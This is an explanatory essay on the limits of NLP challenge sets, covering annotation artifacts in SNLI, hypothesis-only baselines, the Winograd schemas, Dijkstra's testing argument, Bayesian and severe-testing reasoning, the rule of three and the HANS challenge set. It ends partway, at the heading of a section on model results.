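# Why challenge sets can reveal a language model's failures but cannot guarantee its competence

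## What a challenge set is and where the claim about it comes from

A challenge set is a collection of test items that researchers write to probe one weakness of a language model, or its handling of one feature of language, such as negation or pronouns. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs for handling human language, use challenge sets to supplement their ordinary tests, whose items come from the same source as the examples a model learned from. Challenge sets are meant to catch models that do well on ordinary tests by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on many items without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure.

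Researchers often warn that challenge sets have "only negative predictive power". A poor result is evidence that the model lacks competence, meaning the ability to handle all the inputs the task covers, but a good result does not establish that the model is competent.

### Standard test sets and natural language inference

To train and score a model, researchers usually collect one large set of examples with the right answers attached, then divide it. The model learns from the larger part, the training data. A smaller part, the standard test set, is kept out of training, and the model's accuracy is the percentage of those items it gets right. Holding items back guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. But a model can still score well by relying on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, since the test set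 contains it too.

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It neither implies nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so the right label for that pair is "neutral". The task looks like a fair test of comprehension, and researchers treated it as one. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) cite the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg's 2017 remark that solving NLI perfectly would entail human-level understanding of language.

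The dogs in the field come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, a hundred times more than any earlier resource of the kind. Bowman and colleagues assigned 550,152 pairs to training and 10,000 each to development (the tuning of models) and testing, with no photo caption appearing in more than one portion. They also had four more people label each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98%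 of these pairs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used the development portion to evaluate large language models.

### Artifacts and partial-input baselines

Those agreement figures vouch for the items one at a time. The trouble with SNLI appears only in the aggregate. Poliak and colleagues took each word in the hypotheses and computed how often it went with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

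SNLI has three labels in nearly equal numbers, so a word unrelated to the label would have about a third of its occurrences under each. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times in their count, 88% of them in contradictions. "Cat" occurred 49 times, 84% of them in contradictions, and "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that "sleeping" and "cat" almost never occur in implied sentences, in either the training data or the test set. Researchers use the term "artifact" for a pattern like this, which predicts the right answer but is not part of the task.

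Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the patterns to the habits of people working quickly. Most captions describe an activity, so workers could contradict them by writing that the person in the photo was asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, so workers wrote contradictions about cats. Workers who needed an implied sentence tended to replace a specific word with a general one ("animal", "instrument"), and those who needed a neutral one tended to add a purpose, a cause or an adjective. Length was also a partial clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions probably reinforced these habits, because their example answers about the two dogs contained "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

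None of this makes any individual item wrong. For example, one pair in the corpus sets a caption about a man inspecting a uniform against "The man is sleeping", and the two do contradict each other. People who check items one by one will therefore approve them, as Bowman's validators mostly did, but a learning algorithm picks up whatever recurs across half a million pairs.

One way to look for artifacts is to train a model on only part of each item, a so-called partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

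1. Choose which part of the item to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training data.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

For NLI, the usual choice is to keep the hypothesis and discard the premise. Nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" follows from a sentence they have not read, yet a hypothesis-only classifier trained by Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% on the SNLI test set, where always answering with the most common label gives 34.3%. The classifier was crude, treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words and adjacent word pairs. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from more varied kinds of text, the same method scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets where the most common label gives about 35%.

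Poliak and colleagues ran the experiment with a neural model on ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets where workers had been asked to write the hypotheses. But a gain doesn't always mean the dataset is defective. On one dataset the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that were also given the premise. Some of that dataset's hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient, and anyone can guess that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". Such knowledge is arguably part of understanding language, even if it makes the premise unnecessary.

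A high baseline score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model with access to the full item relies on it. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their classifier had got right ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"), and rescored three of the best NLI models of the day. The strongest got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The gap suggests heavy reliance on the artifacts, though the hard items may also be intrinsically harder. The hard items also contain clues of their own. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to those instead.

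The standard test set had not revealed any of this. Training and evaluation data ordinarily contain the same cues by design, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) explain in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*. Relying on those cues therefore raises a model's score.

### Test suites, Winograd schemas and challenge sets

A challenge set breaks this link between training and testing because its items come from a different process. The cues in the training data are unlikely to recur in it, so a model that depends on them should do worse. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, surveyed the sets then in use and found that most targeted NLI or machine translation. Some researchers write the items by hand, typically a few hundred. Others generate thousands, and in one case more than a million,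 by filling templates, extracting sentences from existing text or altering the items of an existing dataset. One method replaces a single word in a pair from SNLI with a synonym, an antonym or a more general term, and a person then checks the result.

The idea is much older than the worry about artifacts. In the 1990s researchers called such collections test suites, and the most ambitious came from a European Commission-funded project that ended in 1996. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues report in *TSNLP* that the project produced about 5,000 items in each of English, French and German, while a popular earlier suite from Hewlett-Packard had 3,000 in English only. They saw realism as the advantage of natural text, while test suites offered systematic coverage, control over the data, ill-formed items and exhaustiveness. Each item isolated one grammatical phenomenon and used a small vocabulary.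 They created ill-formed items by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words in well-formed ones. For example, "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw", which a sound grammar should reject.

The suite's purpose was diagnosis. When the project tried it on a commercial French grammar checker, the checker did well on agreement and badly on complementation (which objects and clauses a word can take), and it accepted many ill-formed sentences. Lehmann and colleagues drew conclusions from the good results as readily as from the bad ones, which is easier to defend when a suite aims to cover a small area of grammar completely than when it samples a large one.

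Test suites then fell out of use for a couple of decades. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them. When test suites returned to evaluate neural networks, most no longer aimed to be exhaustive and concentrated on a few properties of interest.

A second, more ambitious forerunner of the challenge set is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. It consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, an expanded version that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published the following year, gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say which object "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.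 The sentences are paired this way to defeat simple tricks. A rule such as "choose the thing mentioned first" gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets one of them wrong. If a test picks one version of each pair at random, the rule's expected score is 50%.

The strongest claim Levesque and colleagues made was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking, in the full sense usually reserved for people. They settled for the weaker claim that it shows behaviour that would count as thinking in a person.

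The test soon stopped supporting even that. At a competition in 2016 no system did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving the schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Two of the three people who had made the original claim, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, were among the paper's five authors. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to warn Davis that the challenge would attract clever techniques that solved it without addressing the problem of understanding.

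The pairing ruled out only the tricks its designers could foresee. Kocijan and colleagues add that nobody could say with confidence whether a given schema met the design rules. For example, one rule excluded sentences that a program could resolve from how often words occur together, but it didn't specify in which body of text.

### The phrase "negative predictive power"

The usual source for the general claim is a 2020 paper by Gardner and colleagues on contrast sets. A contrast set is a small group of expert-made variants of one test item, most of which change the right answer. In a passage on limitations, they write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A contrast set can reveal that a model draws the line between right and wrong answers in the wrong place around that item, but it cannot confirm that the model draws it correctly. They explain that annotators cannot label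 every possible input near an item, so there are always untested inputs on which the model might fail.

They then apply the same claim to the original test set, adversarial test sets (items altered to make models fail), challenge sets and other ways of perturbing the input. The phrase is therefore not a criticism of challenge sets in particular. A high score on a standard test set has the same limit, with the added problem that the test set shares artifacts with the training data. Schlegel and colleagues use the phrase in their 2024 paper and extend it to partial-input baselines and, in a broader sense, to all empirical research.

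Gardner and colleagues refer the reader to Feng and colleagues for the full argument, but the body of that earlier paper does not contain the phrase, and its argument is about datasets, whereas Gardner's is about models. If a hypothesis-only model scores well, the dataset has a flaw, but Feng and colleagues argue that if it scores badly, the dataset may still be full of artifacts that become visible only when premise and hypothesis appear together. They built datasets to prove this, and they compare the problem to medicine, where ruling out one disease does not show that a patient is healthy. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of 69 papers on weaknesses in NLI data and models, repeats the point that a near-chance baseline does not guarantee data free of cues.

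A high baseline score points to a problem with a dataset, whereas a model's problems show up as a low score on a challenge set. The same reasoning applies to both, because the tester looks for particular faults and cannot list every possible one. Feng and colleagues argue that if researchers could write down every test a model needs to pass, they would already have a set of rules that solves the task and would not need the model.

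The phrase also has a near-twin in medicine and statistics, with which it is easy to confuse. The negative predictive value of a diagnostic test is the probability that a person who tests negative is free of the condition. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no prediction, gives the usual formula:

NPV = TN / (TN + FN)

TN stands for true negatives (healthy people who test negative) and FN for false negatives (ill people who test negative). If 900 people test negative and 891 of them are healthy, the value is 0.99, so a negative result is very reassuring.

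If a challenge set is treated as a diagnostic test for a defect, a model that passes has tested negative. A high negative predictive value would then mean that passing models are nearly always sound, but the NLP phrase is used to deny this. The two expressions agree only if competence is the "condition", so that a failing model tests negative, and few people would call competence a condition. In the NLP phrase, "negative" describes the conclusion a tester may draw, that the model lacks the ability. The phrase also doesn't refer to a calculated value. Doctors can calculate a negative predictive value because they have another way, such as a biopsy, to find out who was ill, but evaluators have no accepted equivalent for a language model's competence.

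## Why a failure proves more than a pass

The claim that a model handles negation covers every sentence that contains a negation, including sentences nobody has written yet. One clear failure refutes the claim as stated. If a model answers that "The man is sleeping" implies "The man is not sleeping", there is at least one negated sentence it does not handle. No number of right answers proves the claim, because the model could still get an untested sentence wrong.

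One valid proof is enough to show that a model can produce one. Failed attempts don't show that it can't, however many there are, since the model might succeed on the next attempt or with a differently worded request.

How much a result proves therefore depends on the form of the claim, not on whether a tester records a "pass" or a "fail". In red-teaming, for example, testers deliberately try to provoke a model into harmful output. A model that produces something dangerous has failed a safety test, but the output also shows what the model is capable of. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if testers wrongly confirm a harmful output 1% of the time, one confirmed output multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged, however many prompts the testers try.

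Competence means being able to handle all the inputs a task covers, so one clear failure disproves it. This is the logical basis of the phrase "negative predictive power". A failure is clear only if the item's official answer is right and the error is more than a slip. Slips happen because most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This randomness also makes a pass weaker evidence. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no observed failures may still have a failure probability above zero. For example, a model that gets an item wrong one time in ten will get through five runs without a mistake 59% of the time.

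### Dijkstra's multiplier

Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. In August 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". A correct program must give the right result for every input, and there are far too many inputs for anyone to demonstrate this by testing a sample.

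In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra worked through his favourite example, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each number can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. The machine performed 2^14 (about 16,000) a second, so trying them all would take 2^40 seconds, which Dijkstra rounded to 30,000 years.

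Programmers care about all of those multiplications, even though the machine would carry out hardly any of them before it wore out. Dijkstra (1970) explained why in *Notes on Structured Programming*. Someone who writes "the product of a and b" in a program does not know which numbers will turn up, and does not want to have to know. They can ignore the particular values only if the circuit multiplies every pair correctly. People who build a product on a language model are in the same position, since they cannot know what their users will type.

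There are also far more possible sentences than cases in Dijkstra's example. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion made sense, 10^62 would remain.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists three exceptions to Dijkstra's rule. A programmer can try every input if there are only a few. They can restrict the claim to a range small enough to test completely, such as the dates people care about. Or they can sort the inputs into classes, prove that a program which handles one member of a class handles them all, and test one member of each.

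The third exception is hard to rely on for language models. A challenge set often contains many sentences built on one pattern, and a model that handles some of them may not handle the others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such failures even in arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, they varied the names and numbers in school word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each, then tested three small models that got nearly all of them right. The remaining failures clustered. On a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. In one case the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls, then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about coffee, 86% of another model's failures occurred when one term of a ratio was 1.

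The 2/7 case doesn't look especially hard, and a tester who tried a few dozen versions might never have tried that one. Dijkstra had warned that sampling can miss "whole classes" of critical cases. He concluded that anyone who wants to be sure has to look inside the mechanism. Researchers now do this with language models as one way to find evidence of competence.

### What a pass does to the odds

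Dijkstra was writing about proof, but a pass that falls well short of proving competence can still be evidence of it. How strong that evidence is depends on what else could have produced the pass.

Suppose a model does well on a standard NLI test, and an evaluator can think of three explanations, to which she gives probabilities. The model may be competent (0.3). It may use shortcut A, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation (0.4). Or it may use shortcut B, answering "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise (0.3).

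The evaluator now builds a challenge set aimed at A. Its items are pairs such as "The man is not sleeping but reading" and "The man is not sleeping", where the hypothesis contains a negation but follows from the premise. A competent model passes with probability 0.95, and a model that uses A passes with probability 0.02. A model that uses B passes with probability 0.9, because its rule happens to give the right answer on nearly all of these pairs.

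After a pass, the evaluator uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities. The evaluator multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of passing under that explanation, then divides each product by their total. The products are 0.285, 0.008 and 0.270, which add up to 0.563. After a failure, the evaluator does the same with the chances of failing.

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
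|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Shortcut A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Shortcut B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The pass nearly rules out shortcut A and raises the probability of competence from 0.30 to 0.51. But it raises the probability of shortcut B, which also started at 0.30, almost as much, because the test hardly distinguishes B from competence.

The failure changes the odds of competence much more than the pass does. Before the test, those odds were 3 to 7. A pass multiplies them by about 2.4, whereas a failure divides them by about 12, because a competent model fails only 5% of the time, while a model that relies on one of the shortcuts passes 40% of the time (averaged over A and B). A failure is therefore still stronger evidence than a pass, even though it doesn't prove that the model is incompetent.

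More tests of the same kind add little evidence of competence. If the model passes a second, independent set aimed at A, the probability of competence rises only from 0.51 to 0.53. A set aimed at B is far more useful. Suppose that models using B pass it with probability 0.02, models using A with probability 0.9, and competent models with probability 0.95 as before. If the model passes this set after the first one, the probability of competence rises from 0.51 to 0.96.

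That is strong evidence of competence only if the list of explanations is complete. Suppose there is a shortcut C, which nobody has thought of and which passes both sets 90% of the time. If C has a prior probability of 0.1, taken from B, then after both passes the probability of competence is 0.75 and the probability of C is 0.22. In practice, the evaluator has no sensible way to choose the prior for C, because C stands for every explanation they have not thought of.

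### Severe tests

In *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (2024), the philosopher Deborah Mayo says that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed, if it were flawed. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test. A claim therefore gains no support from surviving if nobody has tried hard to refute it.

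*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) formally defines a hypothesis as passing a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if it were false. The paper's informal example is a student who gets a very high score on a challenging test. The score is good evidence of mastery if it would be extraordinary for someone who had not mastered most of the material to do as well. Examiners can often assume this about people, but not about language models.

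A pass on the challenge set above strongly supports the claim that the model does not use shortcut A. The set tests that claim severely, because a model that used A would have failed 98% of the time. The pass gives very little support to the broader claim that people usually care about, which is that the model is competent. The set does not test that claim severely, because the model could be using shortcut B, and a model that used B would have failed only 10% of the time.

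Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, separates the goal of finding highly probable claims from that of finding highly well-tested ones. For Mayo, severity serves the second goal, whereas the Bayesian example calculated probabilities for hypotheses. Severity uses only the pass rates here, so nobody has to defend the numbers 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but it yields no overall probability that the model is competent. On challenge sets, the two approaches lead to the same conclusion because both depend on how often an incompetent model would pass.

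Statisticians call reading too much into a pass the fallacy of acceptance. Mayo and Spanos illustrate it with an investigator called Ms Rosy. Suppose she is checking whether the average level of lead in people's blood is above 12 units. Her test raises the alarm if the average of 100 measurements exceeds 12.4. The result is 12.3, so Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is no higher than 12.1. But if the true average were exactly 12.1, a result as low as hers would occur 84% of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The same measurements do support the weaker conclusion that the true average is no higher than 13, with a severity of 0.9997.

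*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to machine learning. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict" as a hypothesis and proposes a test designed so that an algorithm with the relevant flaw will very likely fail.

Kaur shows how much the design of a test matters. If a red-teaming procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, but draws none from a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of drawing harmful output from an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance from a safe one, an evaluator would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence that a model is safe. These figures are illustrative, but the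 same reasoning applies to challenge sets. An item's value as evidence depends on how differently competent and incompetent models respond to it, so its difficulty is no guide to that value.

### How much a clean run rules out

Few people need a model that never makes a mistake. Even fluent speakers sometimes misread negations. A claim about an error rate, such as "the model gets fewer than one negated sentence in a hundred wrong", is more useful than a claim of perfection, and a finite number of passes can support it.

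If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that it gets n random inputs right in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to ln(20)/n, and since ln(20) is 2.996, statisticians call the result the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

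If a model answers all of a thousand questions correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. One wrong answer would raise that limit to about 0.47%.

The rule is a standard tool in drug safety for trials in which nobody had a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before treating a count of zero as reassuring. The same question applies to a challenge set that a program scores.

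More seriously, the limit holds only for the population the items came from, and only if the tester drew them independently and at random. Most challenge sets meet neither condition for the task as a whole. If a researcher generates 1,000 items from one negation template and a model gets them all right, the 0.3% limit applies only to that template, not to negation in general, let alone to English. Hand-written sets are worse in this respect, because nobody can say what population a few hundred sentences invented by a linguist represent.

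When the claim is about a failure rate, a failure does not always outweigh a pass. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other, on a test of 520 prompts. That is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14. A run with exactly one failure is also evidence in the model's favour. It lowers those odds by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

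At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure is again more informative than a clean run. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. The two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and this threshold falls as the test gets larger. So a failure always proves more than a pass only when the claim allows no exceptions. When a claim tolerates some errors, which result proves more depends on how rare the errors are and how many items were tested.

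### Rare failures

The rule of three also runs in reverse, to give the number of tests needed to catch a failure of a given rarity. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Somewhere among the possible inputs is a region where the model behaves badly, and each test input has a probability ε of falling inside it. The chance that m independent tests all miss the region is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To bring that chance down to η, the evaluator needs

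m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

If a region makes up one test input in a thousand, hitting it once takes 1,000 queries on average. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 3,000 queries, and a 99% chance requires about 4,600.

A region that is rare in testing need not be rare in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car. Snow hardly appears in the test data, but a buyer in a snowy region meets it on nearly every trip. Srivastava writes δ for the probability that an input in actual use falls inside the region, and L for the difference between the model's average loss inside and outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main theorem then says that any method of estimating the model's risk in use from m random tests has a worst-case average error of at least

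(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof uses two hypothetical cars. One is safe everywhere, and the other is identical except that it drives badly in snow. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test includes snow, so the two cars produce the same results and the evaluator can only guess which one they have. The cars' true risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. A guess lands on the wrong side half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

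If a buyer always drives in snow (δ = 1), the car always fails in snow (L = 1), and ε = 0.001, the error after 100 tests is at least about 0.23. After 2,996 tests, this lower bound falls to about 0.01.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results does not help an evaluator in the worst case. Srivastava constructs models whose bad region is so scattered that every new query, however it is chosen, has the same probability ε of landing in it. The guaranteed error in this setting is much smaller, though, at most εL/4.

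Both bounds concern worst-case models, and Srivastava states that they don't imply typical trained models have hidden regions of this kind. The theorem about the cars applies only if they behave identically everywhere outside the region. A real car that cannot cope with snow would probably also drive a little oddly in sleet or heavy rain, and an alert tester might notice. The bounds show that random testing cannot guarantee safety against every conceivable model, but they don't measure how often it misleads people about actual ones.

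Real failures also tend to cluster, as they did around the fraction 2/7, and a tester can exploit this by using a challenge set to raise ε. Suppose a model fails on a certain kind of double negative, which makes up one sentence in a thousand in ordinary text but one in ten in a set devoted to negation. Using that set reduces the number of items needed for a 95% chance of exposing the failure from 2,996 to 30. This is the best argument for challenge sets, but they reduce the number only for weaknesses their designers suspected.

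Kim and colleagues automated the search for failures. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value would take about ten million random queries. Their method tests random versions of a problem, notes which names and numbers occur in the failures, and then samples those more heavily. It corrects the final estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer queries than random testing for the same precision. But the method has to find some failures before it can tell what to sample more heavily. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure, and for those a clean record is still as ambiguous as before.

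### Why nobody can remove every artifact

Challenge sets deal with suspected shortcuts one at a time. Removing all the artifacts from a dataset would be better, because then no shortcut could earn a high score on it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is so hard.

In a "competency problem", no single feature of the input carries any information about the right answer. With two possible labels, each must be equally likely given any one word. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The word "amazing" occurs mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in "far from amazing" or in a sarcastic remark, and so reads the rest of the sentence. In a dataset that met this strict standard, "amazing" would occur equally often in both kinds of review, so a model would also have to read the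 rest of the sentence.

People do not produce data like that. Gardner and colleagues model their bias as a process of rejection. Someone draws an example from an ideal, unbiased pool. If it contains "amazing" and has a negative label, they throw it back with probability r and draw again. Half of the examples with "amazing" in the pool are positive, and all of these survive. Half are negative, and only a fraction 1 − r of these survive. The share of positives among the "amazing" examples in the finished dataset is therefore

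1 / (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 with no bias and rises to 1 as r rises to 1. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that this outcome resembles the biases found in real datasets, not that annotators think this way.

Collecting more data by the same process does not reduce the bias. If r is 0.2, the share is 0.556, however large the dataset. But more data makes the deviation from 0.5 harder to mistake for chance. With 100 occurrences of the word, the share is about 1.1 standard errors from 0.5, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is about 11 standard errors away. Gardner and colleagues count a deviation as an artifact when it is statistically significant, so a larger dataset will tend to contain more artifacts even if its annotators are no more biased.

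Models do pick up such weak patterns in practice. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and found a very large number of significant deviations, including for words as bland as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (implied). They then took a model that had learned from general text and that others had fine-tuned, or trained further, on SNLI, and gave it single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least. The average probability that the model gave the label differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for "implied", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral".

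The difference was only 2.2 points on a dataset about a hundred times smaller. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the amount of data, although they also used a different model for that dataset. They also concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

The obvious remedies help only partly. Employing more annotators cancels out personal habits, but not habits that all annotators share or that the instructions suggest. Filtering out the most predictable examples reduces artifacts of all kinds, but in an extreme case such as "nobody" in SNLI, it could remove the word from the data almost entirely.

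Editing existing examples can remove artifacts, which here are words that predict the label, if about half of the edits change the right answer, because a word that editors keep or add then has no fixed connection with either label. In one set of yes-or-no questions, close to half of the edits changed the answer, and nearly all the words stopped predicting it. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the artifacts remained about as strong as before. The mathematical guarantee also requires the edits to be independent of each other in ways that Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for human editors.

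Eisenstein (2022) objects to the standard itself in *Informativeness and Invariance*. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews, and by the strict standard both correlations would be equally spurious. But "pizza" is a clue only because these particular reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. A model that relies on "pizza" will go wrong as soon as the reviewers have other tastes, and much more often than one that relies on "amazing", whose meaning is unlikely to change.

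Such correlations can arise without biased annotators. Eisenstein builds a miniature grammar that generates sentences with a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For all three parts to be uninformative about whether a review is positive, reviewers must praise and criticise each food equally often and negate exactly half of their verbs in both positive and negative reviews. They would have to say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". A larger grammar adds more conditions, so datasets that meet them all will be "vanishingly rare". Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, changing the verb or the adjective would reverse a sentence's meaning, although neither would indicate on average whether the review was positive.

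The disagreement is partly about goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews should use the word "amazing". They are concerned with tests of understanding, and reasonably so, because a model can score well by counting enthusiastic adjectives without understanding the sentences. Eisenstein is concerned with which correlations will cause trouble when the data change, and word frequencies can't show that. Someone who knows the task has to judge that the adjectives in a film review should affect the verdict and the actors' names should not. Dataset builders are therefore in much the same position as people who write challenge sets, because they can remove only the artifacts they have recognised as harmful.

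## What challenge sets found in trained models

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed which shortcuts NLI models had picked up from their training data and built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for them. They reported in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that four models with respectable scores on the standard test gave wrong answers to nearly every HANS item on which the shortcuts fail.

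### Three suspected shortcuts

Each shortcut is a rule for accepting a hypothesis without working out what it means. The word-overlap rule accepts any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. The subsequence rule requires the words to occur side by side and in the same order. The constituent rule also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

The rules are often right. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and the first sentence contains every word of the second. But each rule also accepts hypotheses that don't follow from the premise. McCoy and colleagues searched the 392,702 training examples in MultiNLI for pairs to which each rule applied, and counted how often the rule gave the right answer.

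| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | Training pairs for the rule | Training pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The word-overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. The word-overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies, and the subsequence and constituent rules are each right in about 95% of theirs.

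Even the 261 exceptions do little to discourage a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation, and still use word overlap everywhere else.

### How HANS works

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in all. One template produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They also made sure that no item written for the word-overlap rule falls under either of the narrower rules.

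Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The first is meant to stop a model from relying on plausibility. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore used sentences that stay plausible when the subject and object are swapped, such as ones in which doctors, lawyers and actors see, call or help each other.

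McCoy and colleagues also controlled for vocabulary. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can recognise this only if it has learned that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction the item depends on.

HANS has two labels, "implied" and "not implied", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for these sentences. Each label applies to half of the items, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

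### What the four models did

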